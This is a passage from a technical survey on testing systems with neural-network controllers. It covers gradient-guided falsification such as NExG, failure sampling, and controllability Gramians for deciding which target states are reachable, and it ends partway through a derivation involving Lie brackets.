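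1. It simulates the current start and computes the gap w between the target and the state at time t.
2. It asks the network which change to the start would move the state at time t by sw.
3. It makes this change, keeps the start within the allowed set, and assumes that the state at time t has moved by sw as predicted.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has taken p steps, without simulating.
5. It simulates the new start to find the true gap. The search ends if the gap is small enough or the budget of runs has gone.

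If the predictions are exact, the gap is multiplied by 1 − sp from one simulation to the next. With s = 0.1 and p = 5, it halves each time. The number of runs therefore depends largely on the product sp. On one three-variable system, s = 0.01 with p = 10 and s = 0.1 with p = 1 both took 41 runs, while s = 0.01 with p = 1 took 418. A large product reduces the number of simulations but increases reliance on the network between them.

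### When the search is certain to converge

Goyal and colleagues prove that the loop still converges if the network is accurate enough. The proof requires limits on how much the system can shrink or stretch the distance between two runs. If the runs start a distance d apart, their states at time t must be between η₁d and η₂d apart. Near a single run, η₁ and η₂ are the smallest and largest singular values of S(t).

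The network's error may have a relative part and an absolute part. For every intended movement v no longer than some radius r, its error must be at most

ε_rel × (length of the true change to the start) + ε_abs

Now define

γ = 1 − ε_rel η₂/η₁ and b = ε_abs η₂/γ

If d₀ is the initial distance from the target, the distance after k simulated corrections satisfies

d_k ≤ (1 − spγ)^k d₀ + b/s

The theorem requires γ to be positive, b to be at most r, and s to lie between b/d₀ and the smaller of r/d₀ and 1/p. The part of the gap that depends on the starting distance then shrinks by at least a constant factor with each correction, but an error of b/s may remain. A relative error slows the search, while an absolute error can stop it short of the target. Goyal and colleagues measured an absolute error in *NeuralExplorer* that persisted even for tiny movements, which may be why its searches often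 stalled.

For the cart at p = 20, η₂/η₁ is about 10.9. With s = 0.1, p = 5 and a relative error of 4.6%, γ is about 0.5, and the bound guarantees a hundredfold reduction after 17 corrections instead of 7. Near the origin, η₂/η₁ is about 38, so the relative error would have to be below 2.6%. The networks that Goyal and colleagues trained for 20 systems had average relative errors between 4.2% and 17%. The theorem uses worst-case errors rather than averages, and a search can converge without meeting the theorem's conditions, but those conditions are clearly hard to meet for a well-controlled system.

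The theorem assumes that the search can choose any initial state, whereas a real test usually limits the choice. It also doesn't directly cover the networks used in the experiments, which predict only the direction of the change in the initial state because very small lengths are hard to learn. A fixed rule then sets the length of that change according to the intended movement of the final state. Near the cart's resting point, moving the final state by 0.01 in the most difficult direction requires changing the initial state by about 1.2, but this rule would change it by at most 0.01. The search could therefore be much slower than the formula suggests.

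### Results on 20 benchmarks

The 20 test systems had two to six state variables and neural-network controllers. Goyal and colleagues did 250 trials per system, each with at most 30 runs and a random target they knew the system could reach. They report that the remaining distance to the target was typically 1–4% of the initial distance for NExG and 5–15% for *NeuralExplorer*. The averages for individual systems vary more widely, from 0.3% to 3.9% for NExG and from 4.3% to 22.5% for *NeuralExplorer*. NExG got closer on every system and used fewer runs.

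NExG's success rate fell when Goyal and colleagues drew targets without checking that the system could reach them. They enclosed the reachable states of a two-variable system in a rectangle and drew 200 targets from it, of which NExG reached 137. Most of the failed searches had moved the starting state to the edge of the allowed set, which suggests that many of the 63 missed targets were unreachable.

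To search for violations, NExG picks a random state in the unsafe set and aims for it at the moment when the first run comes closest to it. Goyal and colleagues compared this with S-TaLiRo, again over 250 trials, and gave NExG at most 50 runs per trial. S-TaLiRo had up to 100 on the first 16 systems and 150 on the others. These are the averages for six of the systems:

| System | State variables | S-TaLiRo: runs | S-TaLiRo: robustness value | NExG: runs | NExG: robustness value |
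|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 | −0.01 | 3 | −0.01 |
| 8 | 3 | 36 | 0.008 | 9 | 0.001 |
| 9 | 4 | 76 | 0.005 | 22 | 0.005 |
| 11 | 4 | 95 | 0.031 | 3 | −0.016 |
| 17 | 6 | 150 | 0.10 | 15 | −0.001 |
| 20 | 6 | 145 | 0.14 | 34 | 0.015 |

On system 11, NExG needed an average of 3 runs to find a violation. S-TaLiRo averaged 95 runs, and its average robustness value was still positive. A few of its trials must have succeeded, since its average number of runs is below the limit of 100.

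NExG also failed on average on systems 8, 9 and 20, and on two larger systems with seven and nine state variables. A positive average doesn't mean that every trial failed. On system 8, an unsuccessful trial would have used all 50 runs, so an average of 9 runs means that fewer than one trial in five failed. On system 20, the average was 34 runs, so up to two-thirds of the trials may have failed.

The unsafe sets suited NExG because each was a small box that the system had to avoid during a short interval, so searching for a violation was almost the same as searching for a target state. NExG handles only a subset of temporal-logic requirements, and it can change the initial state but not a disturbance during the run. Yaghoubi and Fainekos's method handles disturbances and a broader range of requirements, but it needs linearisations.

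### Counting the training runs

The average of 3 runs on system 11 doesn't include the simulations used to train the network. For each system, Goyal and colleagues simulated 40 random starts and ten close neighbours of each, 440 runs in total. On system 11, NExG saves about 92 runs per search compared with S-TaLiRo, so it makes up for the 440 training runs after five searches. On system 1, where NExG averages 3 runs and S-TaLiRo averages 12, it saves only nine runs per search and needs 49 searches to make up for them.

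Training the network for system 11 also takes about 11 minutes. If a simulation takes a minute, that is only as long as 11 more runs. If it takes 0.1 seconds, as on the steam condenser, that is as long as 6,600 runs, and it takes 77 searches on system 11 to save as much time as the training took.

Goyal and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that the network learns a general property of the system, which the tester can reuse when the requirement changes. This is an advantage over a search that starts again for each requirement. But engineers often retrain learning-enabled systems many times. Retraining the controller changes the sensitivities, so the tester may have to repeat the 440 runs.

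Finite differences may be better for small systems. System 11 has four state variables, so four extra runs give the whole sensitivity matrix. If a search with finite differences also needed three corrections, it would take about 15 runs without any training. NExG would then save 12 runs per search and need 37 searches to make up for its training. A tester with grey-box access can also avoid the extra runs by computing S(t) during the simulation.

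### Sampling varied failures instead of descending to one

A gradient search usually returns one violation per start, and several starts may lead to the same one. Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, therefore use gradients to draw a varied sample of failures. Let y stand for the uncontrolled conditions, p₀(y) for their probability density and J(y) for the cost of the resulting run, which is high when the system performs badly. They sample y from a distribution proportional to

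p₀(y) e^J(y)

Conditions that are likely or damaging therefore appear more often. Suppose one failure has a density of 0.1 and a cost of 3, and another has a density of 0.2 and a cost of 2. Their weights are 2.0 and 1.5. If the two regions are equally large, a sampler will draw from them in a ratio of 58 to 42, whereas a search for the highest cost would return only the first.

The sampler moves y a small distance along the gradient of log p₀(y) + J(y), adds random noise, and then accepts or rejects the result by a rule that keeps the overall distribution correct. This is the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, or MALA. Without the gradient, it becomes an ordinary random walk. The noise lets the sampler leave one failure and find others, though it may rarely cross between distant failures. To reduce this problem, Dawson and Fan can run several samplers in parallel and multiply J by a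 factor that rises gradually from 0 to 1, so that the samplers explore likely conditions first and concentrate on failures later.

The method alternates between finding failures and adjusting the design to avoid them. Dawson and Fan tested it on problems including drone formations, power grids and an aircraft's ground-collision avoidance system with a neural-network controller. They then simulated each final design under 100,000 random conditions. On the drone and power-grid problems, designs from ordinary gradient descent had many bad outcomes in the random tests, even though they had appeared to have no failures left. The sampled failures predicted the worst cases more accurately.

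The gradient-based version produced final designs with up to ten times lower loss than the random-walk version, in as few as half the iterations. But computing gradients typically made the program two to three times slower, so even halving the iterations may not save time. The better designs are a stronger reason to use gradients than the speed. The method also requires a differentiable simulator and a known probability distribution for the conditions.

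*RADIUM* (Dawson, Parashar and Fan, 2024) extended the method to systems that steer by camera, using differentiable rendering to compute gradients through the images. It also limited the weight given to severity, so that one extreme failure can't dominate the sample. Once a run's cost exceeds a failure threshold, a higher cost can raise the run's weight by at most a factor of 2.7. The paper reports that repairing the controller this way made it up to five times more robust in tests on real hardware.

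### Work since 2025

These steering results all date from 2018 to 2024, and later work on different tasks supports combining gradients with sampling. *Fail2Progress* (2025) generates training data that resemble a robot's past failures. It uses Stein variational inference, which moves a group of samples along gradients while keeping them apart. In its data, 96.2% of the relations between objects matched the failure cases, compared with 90.4% for gradients alone and 89.7% for rejection sampling. The robot actions also varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.673 metres, compared with 0.523 for rejection sampling and 0.347 for gradients alone, the lowest of any method compared.

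In spacecraft design, *Gradient-Informed Monte Carlo Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models for Low-Thrust Trajectory Design* (2025) compared MALA with a random walk. The share of sampled trajectories that met the constraints rose from 17.34% to 63.01%. The gradient methods took longer per step because they had to compute the sensitivity matrix, but they still performed better overall after accounting for the extra time. The task was to find usable trajectories, not failures, so the result is stronger evidence for the sampler than for its use in testing.

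Smooth versions of the robustness value have also developed since Yaghoubi and Fainekos avoided them in 2018 for lack of mature tools. *SparseMax-dSTL* (2026) is a recent example, and its predecessors include STLCG++ from 2025. A common approach replaces the minimum of n values with

−(1/β) ln( e^(−βa₁) + … + e^(−βa_n) )

where a larger β gives a closer approximation. The result can be too low by up to ln(n)/β. With 1,000 moments and β = 100, the error can reach 0.07, which is enough to make a passing run look like a violation. A tester who uses this formula to guide a search should check the final run with the exact robustness value.

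Learned models still require the training computation that limits NExG. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) offers a decision tree as an alternative to its own neural network, partly because training a network can take a lot of computation. The tree also handles general temporal-logic requirements, while the network handles only requirements about reaching a set of states.

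A model trained to generate failures won't necessarily generate varied ones either. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) trained a generative model on collisions at a simulated crossroads. Collisions with vehicles from the north were much more frequent, so they soon dominated the training data, and the model missed collisions with vehicles from other directions.

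Most demonstrations of methods for finding rare failures have used simple academic driving systems. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) instead tests commercial self-driving truck software. It uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely sensor noise that leads to a collision, and a generative model to find a wider range of failures. It then groups the failures by their main patterns of noise and shows that a generalised pattern can reproduce a failure in the same scenario and in similar ones. Neither search uses the simulator's derivatives, so it remains unclear whether gradient steering would work as well on commercial software.

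## Using controllability to decide which states are worth aiming at

Steering tests toward a state that the system can't reach wastes simulations. Testers can use controllability theory to rule out some of these states before running any simulations.

Control engineers usually use controllability analysis to find how the controller's command can affect the plant. A tester can use the same mathematics to find how a disturbance can affect the closed loop despite the controller's corrections. The matrix A then includes the network's Jacobian, and B describes how the disturbance enters.

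Controllability has a different meaning in the road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262. The standard's vocabulary, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), defines it as the ability of the people involved, who can include the driver, passengers and people near the vehicle, to avoid harm by reacting in time. FAME's *Controllability* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded taxonomy of automated driving, adds that it appears in hazard analysis as the parameter C. A car that drifts slowly in a crosswind may be easy for its driver to correct, and so controllable in the standard's sense, whether or not the wind can bring about every combination of position and speed.

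### The rank test

A linear system x' = Ax + Bw is controllable if some disturbance, of any size, can take it from any state to any other in a given time. To check this, the tester places the matrices

B, AB, A²B, …, A^(n−1)B

side by side and computes the rank of the result, which is the number of independent directions among its columns. The system is controllable if the rank equals n, the number of state variables. B contains the directions in which the disturbance pushes the state directly, AB the directions in which those pushes then carry it, and so on. Higher powers of A add no new directions.

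For the saturated cart, B = (0; 1) and AB = (1; 0). The disturbance changes the velocity, and the velocity changes the position. The matrix [B AB] has rank 2, so the cart passes the rank test.

Two saturated carts in the same wind fail the controllability test. Together they have four state variables, but the rank is still 2, because the wind moves both carts equally. It can't change the distance between them or the difference in their velocities. A tester who wants them to collide has to change their starting states instead.

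The rank test only gives a yes or no. Suppose the disturbance is an error in the cart's position sensor. At p = 20 it affects the acceleration through the slope s, which is about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁷. The cart formally passes the test, but in the linear model only an extremely large error could move it noticeably. *Controllability-Constrained Deep Network Models for Enhanced Control of Dynamical Systems* (2023) contrasts the rank test with a "degree of controllability", which comes from the controllability Gramian and measures how easily an input moves the state in each direction.

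### The least energy needed to reach a state

Let z be the difference between the target and the state that the undisturbed run reaches at time T. Let k(τ) be the effect on the final state of a brief unit push at time τ. In a linear system the effects add up, so a disturbance reaches the target if

∫ k(τ) w(τ) dτ = z

with the integral running from 0 to T. The energy of the disturbance is ∫ w(τ)² dτ, and the controllability Gramian is

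Γ = ∫ k(τ) k(τ)ᵀ dτ

If Γ is invertible, the disturbance w*(τ) = k(τ)ᵀ Γ⁻¹ z reaches the target, because substituting it into the first equation gives ΓΓ⁻¹z = z. Its energy is zᵀΓ⁻¹z.

No other disturbance can reach the target with less. Any other one that works has the form w* + d, where d has no effect on the final state, so ∫ k d dτ = 0. The energy of the sum is the energy of w*, plus the energy of d, plus 2 ∫ w* d dτ. The last term equals 2zᵀΓ⁻¹ ∫ k d dτ, which is zero. Adding d therefore never lowers the energy, and the least energy needed is

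E = zᵀ Γ⁻¹ z

If Γ has no inverse, there is a direction in which no push at any time moves the final state, and the system fails the rank test. Otherwise, the eigenvectors of Γ show in which directions the state is easy or hard to move. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) notes that the energy needed in the hardest direction is inversely related to the smallest eigenvalue.

The tester can use this to exclude targets. If |w| never exceeds 0.5, then w² never exceeds 0.25, so the disturbance has at most 0.25T of energy over T seconds and cannot reach a target that needs more.

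### Shifting the saturated cart by 1

Suppose the tester wants the saturated cart to end 1 unit further to the right than it would without a disturbance, but at the same velocity. A push at time τ changes the final velocity by 1 and the final position by T − τ, so k(τ) = (T − τ; 1) and

Γ = (T³/3, T²/2; T²/2, T)

The top-left entry of Γ⁻¹ is 12/T³, which is the energy needed for z = (1; 0).

The disturbance produces the largest possible shift by pushing right at full strength for the first half of the run and left at full strength for the second half. The extra velocity rises to 0.25T and falls back to zero, which moves the cart by 0.5T²/4.

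| T (seconds) | Energy needed | Energy available | Largest shift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.768 | 0.625 | 0.78 | The test rules the target out |
| 2.7 | 0.610 | 0.675 | 0.91 | The target passes but is unreachable |
| 3.0 | 0.444 | 0.750 | 1.13 | The target passes and is reachable |

At T = 2.7 the disturbance can supply enough total energy to reach the target, but not at the right moments. The least-energy disturbance starts with a push of 6/T², or 0.82, well above the limit of 0.5. At T = 3 the least-energy disturbance still starts above the limit, at 0.67, but a steady push of 0.44 that reverses halfway reaches the target with slightly more energy. From about T = 3.46 the least-energy disturbance stays within the limit throughout, so simulating it reaches the target directly.

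In a linear system, the energy test therefore never excludes a reachable state, but passing it doesn't prove that a state is reachable.

A sharper test is to check one direction at a time. For any row of weights c, a disturbance of at most 0.5 can change the weighted sum of the final state variables by at most 0.5 ∫ |c k(τ)| dτ. One backward pass of the adjoint equation gives c k(τ) for the whole run. At T = 2.7 with c = (1, −T/2), this limit is 0.91. The target requires a change of 1, so it is unreachable. But the tester has to choose a good direction, while the Gramian covers all directions at once.

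### Screening a list of targets

A tester who knows only the range of each state variable will choose many unreachable targets. After three seconds, the disturbance can change the saturated cart's position by up to 2.25 and its velocity by up to 1.5, in either direction. These ranges define a box with an area of 4.5 × 3 = 13.5, but the states the cart can reach cover only 4.5, a third of the box.

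The missing states are mostly in two corners. A cart that ends far to the right of its undisturbed position has had rightward pushes for most of the run, so it can't also be moving left much faster than in the undisturbed run. Reaching the corner with a position shift of 2.25 and a velocity shift of −1.5 takes an energy of 9.75, thirteen times the 0.75 available.

If the tester draws 200 random targets from the box, about 67 are reachable. The energy test excludes about 115 of the unreachable ones without simulation, but the other 18 or so pass it.

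### Linearising along a run

For a nonlinear system, the tester can compute A and B along a finished run and use the resulting sensitivities to calculate k(τ). Islam and Bhadani (2026) prove in *Control-Theoretic View of Neural ODEs* that the linearised system is controllable over the interval if and only if Γ has full rank. They stress that this result is exact only for the linearised system. For the nonlinear system, it describes what small inputs can do near that one run.

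The energy test loses its guarantee too. For the cart linearised at the origin, the test gives a maximum distance of 0.42 from the origin after three seconds. But a steady push of 0.5 takes the real cart to 0.445, because its neuron pushes back less than it does in the linear model. A tester who relied on the test would have excluded a reachable state. A target near the energy limit is therefore safer to keep than to discard. States that a system can reach only by a nonlinear manoeuvre can lie much further outside the limit.

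Islam and Bhadani also warn about systems with more than one resting point. The vehicle that settles on either side of an obstacle, with x' = x − x³ + w, is an example. If the limit on w is 0.3, the vehicle can never cross to the other side, because its own dynamics push it back at a rate of up to 0.385 along the way. If the limit is 0.5, it can cross. The Gramian at x = 1 is the same in both cases, because it is computed from the linearisation at that point, which doesn't capture how strongly the vehicle is pushed back between the two sides.

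The paper's example is a neural network trained to imitate an electrical circuit with two state variables. The computed Gramians had full rank along the tested runs, as theory predicts for the real circuit. This is an easy test because the circuit is linear. All the training runs also used the same constant input voltage, so the training data had no examples of how the circuit responds when the input changes, which is what a controllability Gramian measures.

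### Estimating the Gramian from simulations

A tester with black-box access can estimate Γ from simulation runs. *emgr* (2016) defines an empirical Gramian that uses one simulation for each input at each of several push sizes. For each simulation, the tester subtracts a reference state from the recorded states, multiplies each difference by its transpose and sums the products over time. The tester then divides each sum by the square of the push size and averages over the sizes. For a stable linear system and very brief pushes, the result equals the ordinary Gramian.

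For the saturated cart, the tester has to subtract the undisturbed run instead of a fixed state, because the cart moves even without the push. A brief push that adds 0.1 to the velocity changes the position by 0.1r after r seconds. Dividing both changes by 0.1 and adding up their products over three seconds gives (9, 4.5; 4.5, 3), the same as the formula for Γ at T = 3. One extra simulation is enough because a push has the same effect whenever it happens. If the cart comes out of saturation during the run, pushes at different times have different effects, so the tester has to simulate several of them.

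Random runs can also be used to estimate Γ. If the disturbance is independent noise, the covariance of the final state (the matrix of its variances and correlations) equals Γ multiplied by the strength of the noise. In the earlier example, w took a new value between −0.5 and 0.5 every tenth of a second. Its strength is the variance, 1/12, times the step length, 0.1, or about 0.0083. For the cart near the origin, the position entry of Γ approaches 0.25 in a long run. The predicted standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.0083, or about 0.046, which is close to the earlier figure of about 0.05. Runs without a failure can therefore still show which directions the disturbance can influence.

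Both estimates have a weaker basis when the system is nonlinear. *Noise Response Data Reveal Novel Controllability Gramian for Nonlinear Network Dynamics* (2016) argues that no theory supports using the empirical Gramian for nonlinear systems. It proposes a different one, equal to the covariance of the undisturbed system's response to noise. But a covariance mostly reflects typical runs, and a tester is looking for unusual ones. The least-energy argument also assumes that the effects of separate pushes add up, so an empirical Gramian of a nonlinear system can't prove that a target is unreachable.

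### Large systems and numerical rank

In a large system, computing Γ can hide the directions in which the disturbance can't move the final state. Sensitivity-based algorithms avoid this by working with k(τ) directly. The tester computes k(τ) at n or more moments of a run, puts the results side by side in a matrix and finds its singular values. Each singular value of zero corresponds to one of these directions, and the matching singular vector shows which state variables make it up. For the two carts in the same wind, two of the four singular values are zero, and their vectors combine the two positions or the two velocities with opposite signs.

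The Gramian squares these values. If the smallest is 10⁻⁹ times the largest, double-precision arithmetic can distinguish it from zero in the unsquared matrix, but not in the Gramian, where the ratio is 10⁻¹⁸. Testers usually look for a gap of several orders of magnitude between the small values and the rest, and treat the values below the gap as zero.

How far the result applies depends on the activation functions. If every function in the system is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around each point, a direction that is uncontrollable along a typical run is uncontrollable everywhere. Tanh is analytic, but ReLU is not. If the cart's neuron cut off its output exactly at −1 and 1, as a combination of ReLU neurons can, a small sensor error would have no effect at p = 20, although near the origin it would move the cart.

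The tanh cart is not much safer in practice, because a computer will treat its slope of 10⁻¹⁷ at p = 20 as zero. The tester should therefore check several runs from different regions.

### Learning the Jacobian from data

The tester may have recorded trajectories but no simulator that can restart from any state. Fitting a model to the data and differentiating it is risky, because a model can predict the states well and still have inaccurate derivatives. *Characterizing control between interacting subsystems with deep Jacobian estimation* (Eisen, Ostrow and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a network, JacobianODE, to output the Jacobian directly.

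The data don't contain Jacobians to compare with the network's output, so JacobianODE trains the network by reducing the error in its predictions of the next states. It makes these predictions by integrating the Jacobian along a path between two states, which gives the difference between the system's rates of change at those states. The integral around any closed loop must be zero, so the training also penalises Jacobians that break this rule. Eisen and colleagues report better Jacobian estimates than existing methods on several test systems, including chaotic ones with many variables.

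They then split the state into two parts and compute a Gramian for the influence of one part on the other. Its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, measures how easily the first part moves the second on average, and its smallest eigenvalue measures how easily it does so in the hardest direction. A tester could treat the disturbance as the first part and the vehicle as the second. Eisen and colleagues, who were interested in the brain, applied the method to a recurrent network trained on a memory task and found that its "sensory" area gained more control over its "cognitive" area during training. They also used the learned Jacobians to steer the network's behaviour.

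The main weakness for a tester is that the estimates are least reliable at the rare states the tester wants to reach, because those states have the least data near them.

### Use with learned controllers

None of these Gramian studies tests a physical system under a learned controller. Islam and Bhadani analyse a learned model of a plant, while Eisen and colleagues analyse a network with no plant. *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability-Observability Tests* (2026) uses the covariance of a network's hidden activations to estimate how many dimensions each layer needs, so that engineers can compress the network. The same calculation works for a closed loop, because A already includes the network's Jacobian, but there is little evidence of how many simulations it would save.

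Reachability bounds are more directly useful for deciding which states are worth aiming at. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023) calculates upper and lower limits for each state variable, accounting for both the network and the disturbance. It does this by simulating a larger system whose variables are the limits. Every reachable state lies between the limits, so any state outside them is unreachable, even though the system is nonlinear. The method needs white-box access.

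The earlier range of 13.25 to 17.75 for the cart came from a simple calculation of this kind. Such limits can be loose. They include the whole box of targets for the saturated cart, though two-thirds of it is unreachable, and they don't rule out a shift of 1 at T = 2.5, which the energy test does. A tester can use both methods, but when the system is nonlinear, only the interval limits can be treated as proof that a state is unreachable.

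### Coverage Explorer

A tester can also find out which states are reachable by trying to reach them. In *Coverage Explorer*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) repeatedly choose a target in a poorly covered part of the state space and try to drive the simulator there. They treat the simulator as a black box and plan the inputs with a Koopman model, which approximates a nonlinear system by a linear one with more variables.

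A small example shows how extra variables can help. Take the system

x₁' = −x₁ and x₂' = −x₂ + x₁²

The x₁² term makes the system nonlinear. Adding a third variable y = x₁² gives the linear equations x₁' = −x₁, x₂' = −x₂ + y and y' = −2y. Few systems become exactly linear this way, so Sheikhi and Bak fit a linear model to many randomly chosen wave-shaped functions of the state.

The training works as follows:

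1. The program simulates random inputs and records the trajectories.
2. It groups similar trajectories into clusters and keeps the most dissimilar ones from each.
3. It fits a Koopman model to them.
4. It draws a box around all the data and a convex region around each cluster. New targets must lie inside the box but outside the convex regions.
5. Among these targets, it favours those where the coverage score based on bell curves is low.
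6. It uses model predictive control to drive the simulator towards each target. This technique plans a sequence of inputs with the model, applies the first part, and plans again from the state that results.
7. It adds the new trajectories to the data and returns to step 2.

After the last round, the program generates the actual tests in the same way with the final model.

The fourth step is a rough substitute for a reachability calculation. A target close to known states is more likely to be reachable, and the model is more likely to be accurate there. Choosing targets this way, instead of drawing them from anywhere in the box, raised the coverage score by 72% for a simple car model, 53% for an aircraft collision-avoidance system and 27% for an automatic transmission. But the box still includes impossible combinations, such as the two empty corners for the saturated cart, and a Gramian could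 be used to rule out some of them before any simulation.

The collision-avoidance system, a version of ACAS Xu for unmanned aircraft, is the only one of the three with a learned controller. Its neural networks choose whether to fly on or turn weakly or strongly to the left or right. Coverage Explorer steers the other aircraft, the intruder, towards different positions so that the networks have to react. The intruder is therefore the disturbance, which the tester uses to explore how the closed loop behaves.

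Sheikhi and Bak compared the final tests with random inputs and with S-TaLiRo, using equal numbers of test cases for each system. These are the mean coverage scores and standard deviations over ten repetitions:

| Method | Car | Collision avoidance | Transmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage Explorer | 2,450 ± 119 | 5,500 ± 90 | 490 ± 15 |
| Random inputs | 300 ± 12 | 2,300 ± 46 | 190 ± 4 |
| S-TaLiRo | 10 ± 5 | 64 ± 33 | 360 ± 11 |

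Coverage Explorer scored about eight times as high as random inputs on the car and about two and a half times as high on the other two systems. These differences are far larger than the variation between repetitions. However, Coverage Explorer, like CPSFuzz, is designed to raise the score that the experiment measures. Each method also ran the same number of test cases, but that number appears to exclude the simulations used to train the model.

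The comparison with S-TaLiRo is much less informative. For the car, S-TaLiRo had to find a run that violated the requirement that neither position coordinate should ever be zero. The car starts at the origin, so every run immediately violates the requirement as written, leaving nothing to search for. The collision-avoidance requirement has the same problem. Only the transmission had a meaningful requirement, about how long it stays in fourth gear, and Coverage Explorer's advantage there was about a third.

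The Koopman model may also limit which targets the program can reach. Sheikhi and Bak use a model in which an input has the same effect on the extra variables in every state. Islam and Bhadani let the effect depend on the state, which is more realistic for a car, where the same turn of the wheel moves the car further sideways at high speed. They also doubt that one linear model can represent a system with several resting points. An inaccurate model can make the program miss a target that better inputs would have reached, but it can't create a false result, because the simulator produces every state that counts towards coverage.

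### What a missed target means

NExG reached 137 of 200 targets (68.5%) sampled evenly from a rectangle around the reachable states of a two-variable system. Goyal and colleagues had no formula for the reachable set, so they used the search to outline it. They started from the final state of a random run, pushed that state as far as they could up and down along each axis, and drew the rectangle through the four extremes. They counted a target as reached if a run came within 0.004 of it.

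With 200 targets, sampling error alone gives a margin of about 6 percentage points, but the shape of the outline matters more. When Goyal and colleagues pushed in different directions and drew a tighter outline, the search reached a much larger share of the targets, so the rectangle probably had unreachable corners. The outline can also be too small if the search stops short of a true extreme.

Some of the 63 missed targets may be reachable, because the search has a limited number of runs, its network gives only approximate directions, and it tries only one path from one starting run. Most failed searches ended on the edge of the allowed set of initial states, but a search can end there even when the target is reachable.

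If a search ends on the edge of the allowed starting range, that is not evidence that the target is unreachable. Suppose the vehicle with x' = x − x³ may start anywhere between −1 and 1, and the target is −0.9 after three seconds. A start at −0.10 reaches it. Now suppose a search begins at 0.5 and uses the exact inverse sensitivity to try to close a tenth of the gap with each step. Because the sensitivity at 0.5 is only 0.02, the linear estimate gives a step of almost −10, and the start is limited to −1, the edge of the range. The next step overshoots to the opposite edge, 1, and the search alternates between the two edges indefinitely. NExG takes shorter steps and would avoid this particular problem.

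A tester should therefore keep three lists: targets that a run has reached, targets that a sound bound has excluded, and targets that remain undecided. The lists give a range for how much of the reachable set the search has covered. In the NExG experiment, the search reached 137 of 200 targets, so it reached between 68.5% of the reachable ones, if all 63 missed targets were reachable, and 100%, if none were. If a bound had excluded 50 of the 63, the lower figure would be 137 out of 150, or 91%.

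## Where linear analysis misleads, and how to detect it

Testers often use linear estimates to decide which runs and targets to drop, even though these estimates are not sound bounds. If a wrong estimate leads a tester to skip a run, the mistake stays hidden because no simulation follows to reveal it. A wrong estimate is less harmful when it is used to steer a search, because the next simulation shows where the system went and the search can correct itself.

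### A narrow fault

Suppose a controller has one input x between 0 and 1, and training has left this extra term in its output:

500 [ReLU(x − 0.53) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.54) + ReLU(x − 0.55)]

The term is zero up to x = 0.53, rises to a peak of 5 at 0.54 and falls back to zero at 0.55. It stays at zero after that because the three slopes (500, −1,000 and 500) cancel. Outside this band of width 0.02, the faulty controller has the same output and Jacobian as a controller without the fault, so a tester cannot detect the fault from derivatives at 0.5 or 0.6, even if they are exact.

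Each uniform random sample has a 2% chance of landing in the band. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, the tester needs 149 samples, since ln(0.05) / ln(0.98) ≈ 148.3. If the fault appears only when three separate inputs are all in bands of this width, the tester needs about 374,000 samples.

A run can also cross the band without triggering the fault. If x moves at 1 unit per second and the controller reads its sensors ten times a second, x moves 0.1 units between readings, and only one crossing in five includes a reading inside the band. When a reading does fall inside the band, the controller holds the faulty command for a tenth of a second, so the fault has a larger effect than it would with a continuous controller.

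Derivatives become useful again once a sample is inside the band. At x = 0.531 the extra output is only 0.5, which might look harmless, but its slope is 500. A tester who records the largest entry of the network's Jacobian throughout every run can detect such a fault even if the run reaches only the edge of the band.

### Saturated and inactive neurons

A vanishing gradient is a derivative too close to zero to guide a search. It shows that small changes have no effect, but testers can easily mistake this for evidence that larger changes have none either.

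Suppose the cart is at rest at p = 20 and its position sensor has an error e. The derivative of the command with respect to e is about −1.7 × 10⁻¹⁷. If the sensor fails and reads zero, the neuron receives 0 instead of 20 and its command is zero, so the cart is still at 20 after three seconds. With a working sensor it would be at 15.5. The failure therefore changes the cart's position by 4.5, while the linear estimate of that change is less than a millionth.

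An inactive ReLU neuron has a slope of exactly zero, and so does the contact force between objects that aren't touching. *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025) gives the example of a robot's hand near an object: until they touch, the gradient doesn't show which way to move the hand to reach the object. Shu and colleagues launched a simulated chain of masses and springs at a wall and differentiated the contact energy with respect to the launch speed. At 5 of the 60 speeds they tried, the chain did not reach the wall in time and the derivative was exactly zero. A more accurate method of differentiation can't help, because zero is the correct derivative.

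The simplest check is to simulate each input at both ends of its allowed range, which takes 20 runs for ten inputs. A tester can also smooth the response by averaging it over random changes to the input. If the changes are uniform between −a and a, the derivative of the averaged response f is

[f(x + a) − f(x − a)] / 2a

For the cart's command at p = 20, the smoothed derivative with a = 25 is −0.04, which is small but large enough to guide a search. With a = 5, the neuron stays saturated throughout, so the smoothed derivative is still effectively zero.

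### A robot that can't move sideways

Linear controllability analysis can rule out states that a system can reach. Suppose the tester controls a small wheeled robot that may get in the way of the vehicle under test. Its state is its position (x, y) and heading θ, and the tester chooses its forward speed v and turning rate ω:

x' = v cos θ, y' = v sin θ, θ' = ω

When the robot is at rest with θ = 0, every entry of A is zero, because the heading does not affect the motion when v = 0. The columns of B are (1, 0, 0) for driving and (0, 0, 1) for turning. The controllability matrix therefore has rank 2 out of 3, and the missing direction is y, or sideways. The Gramian leads to the same conclusion, since no amount of energy moves the linearised robot sideways.

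Yet drivers park cars sideways every day. The robot can do so in four moves:

1. It drives forward a distance ε and reaches (ε, 0, 0).
2. It turns left through an angle ε and reaches (ε, 0, ε).
3. It drives backwards a distance ε and reaches (ε − ε cos ε, −ε sin ε, ε).
4. It turns right through an angle ε and reaches (ε − ε cos ε, −ε sin ε, 0).

For ε = 0.1, the robot ends 0.00998 to the right of its starting point and 0.0005 ahead of it. The sideways distance is close to ε² and has no first-order part, so a linearisation misses it.

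A Lie bracket gives the missing direction without any trial manoeuvres. Let g₁ = (cos θ, sin θ, 0) be the motion that driving produces and g₂ = (0, 0, 1) the motion that turning produces. With D for the Jacobian with respect to the state, the bracket is

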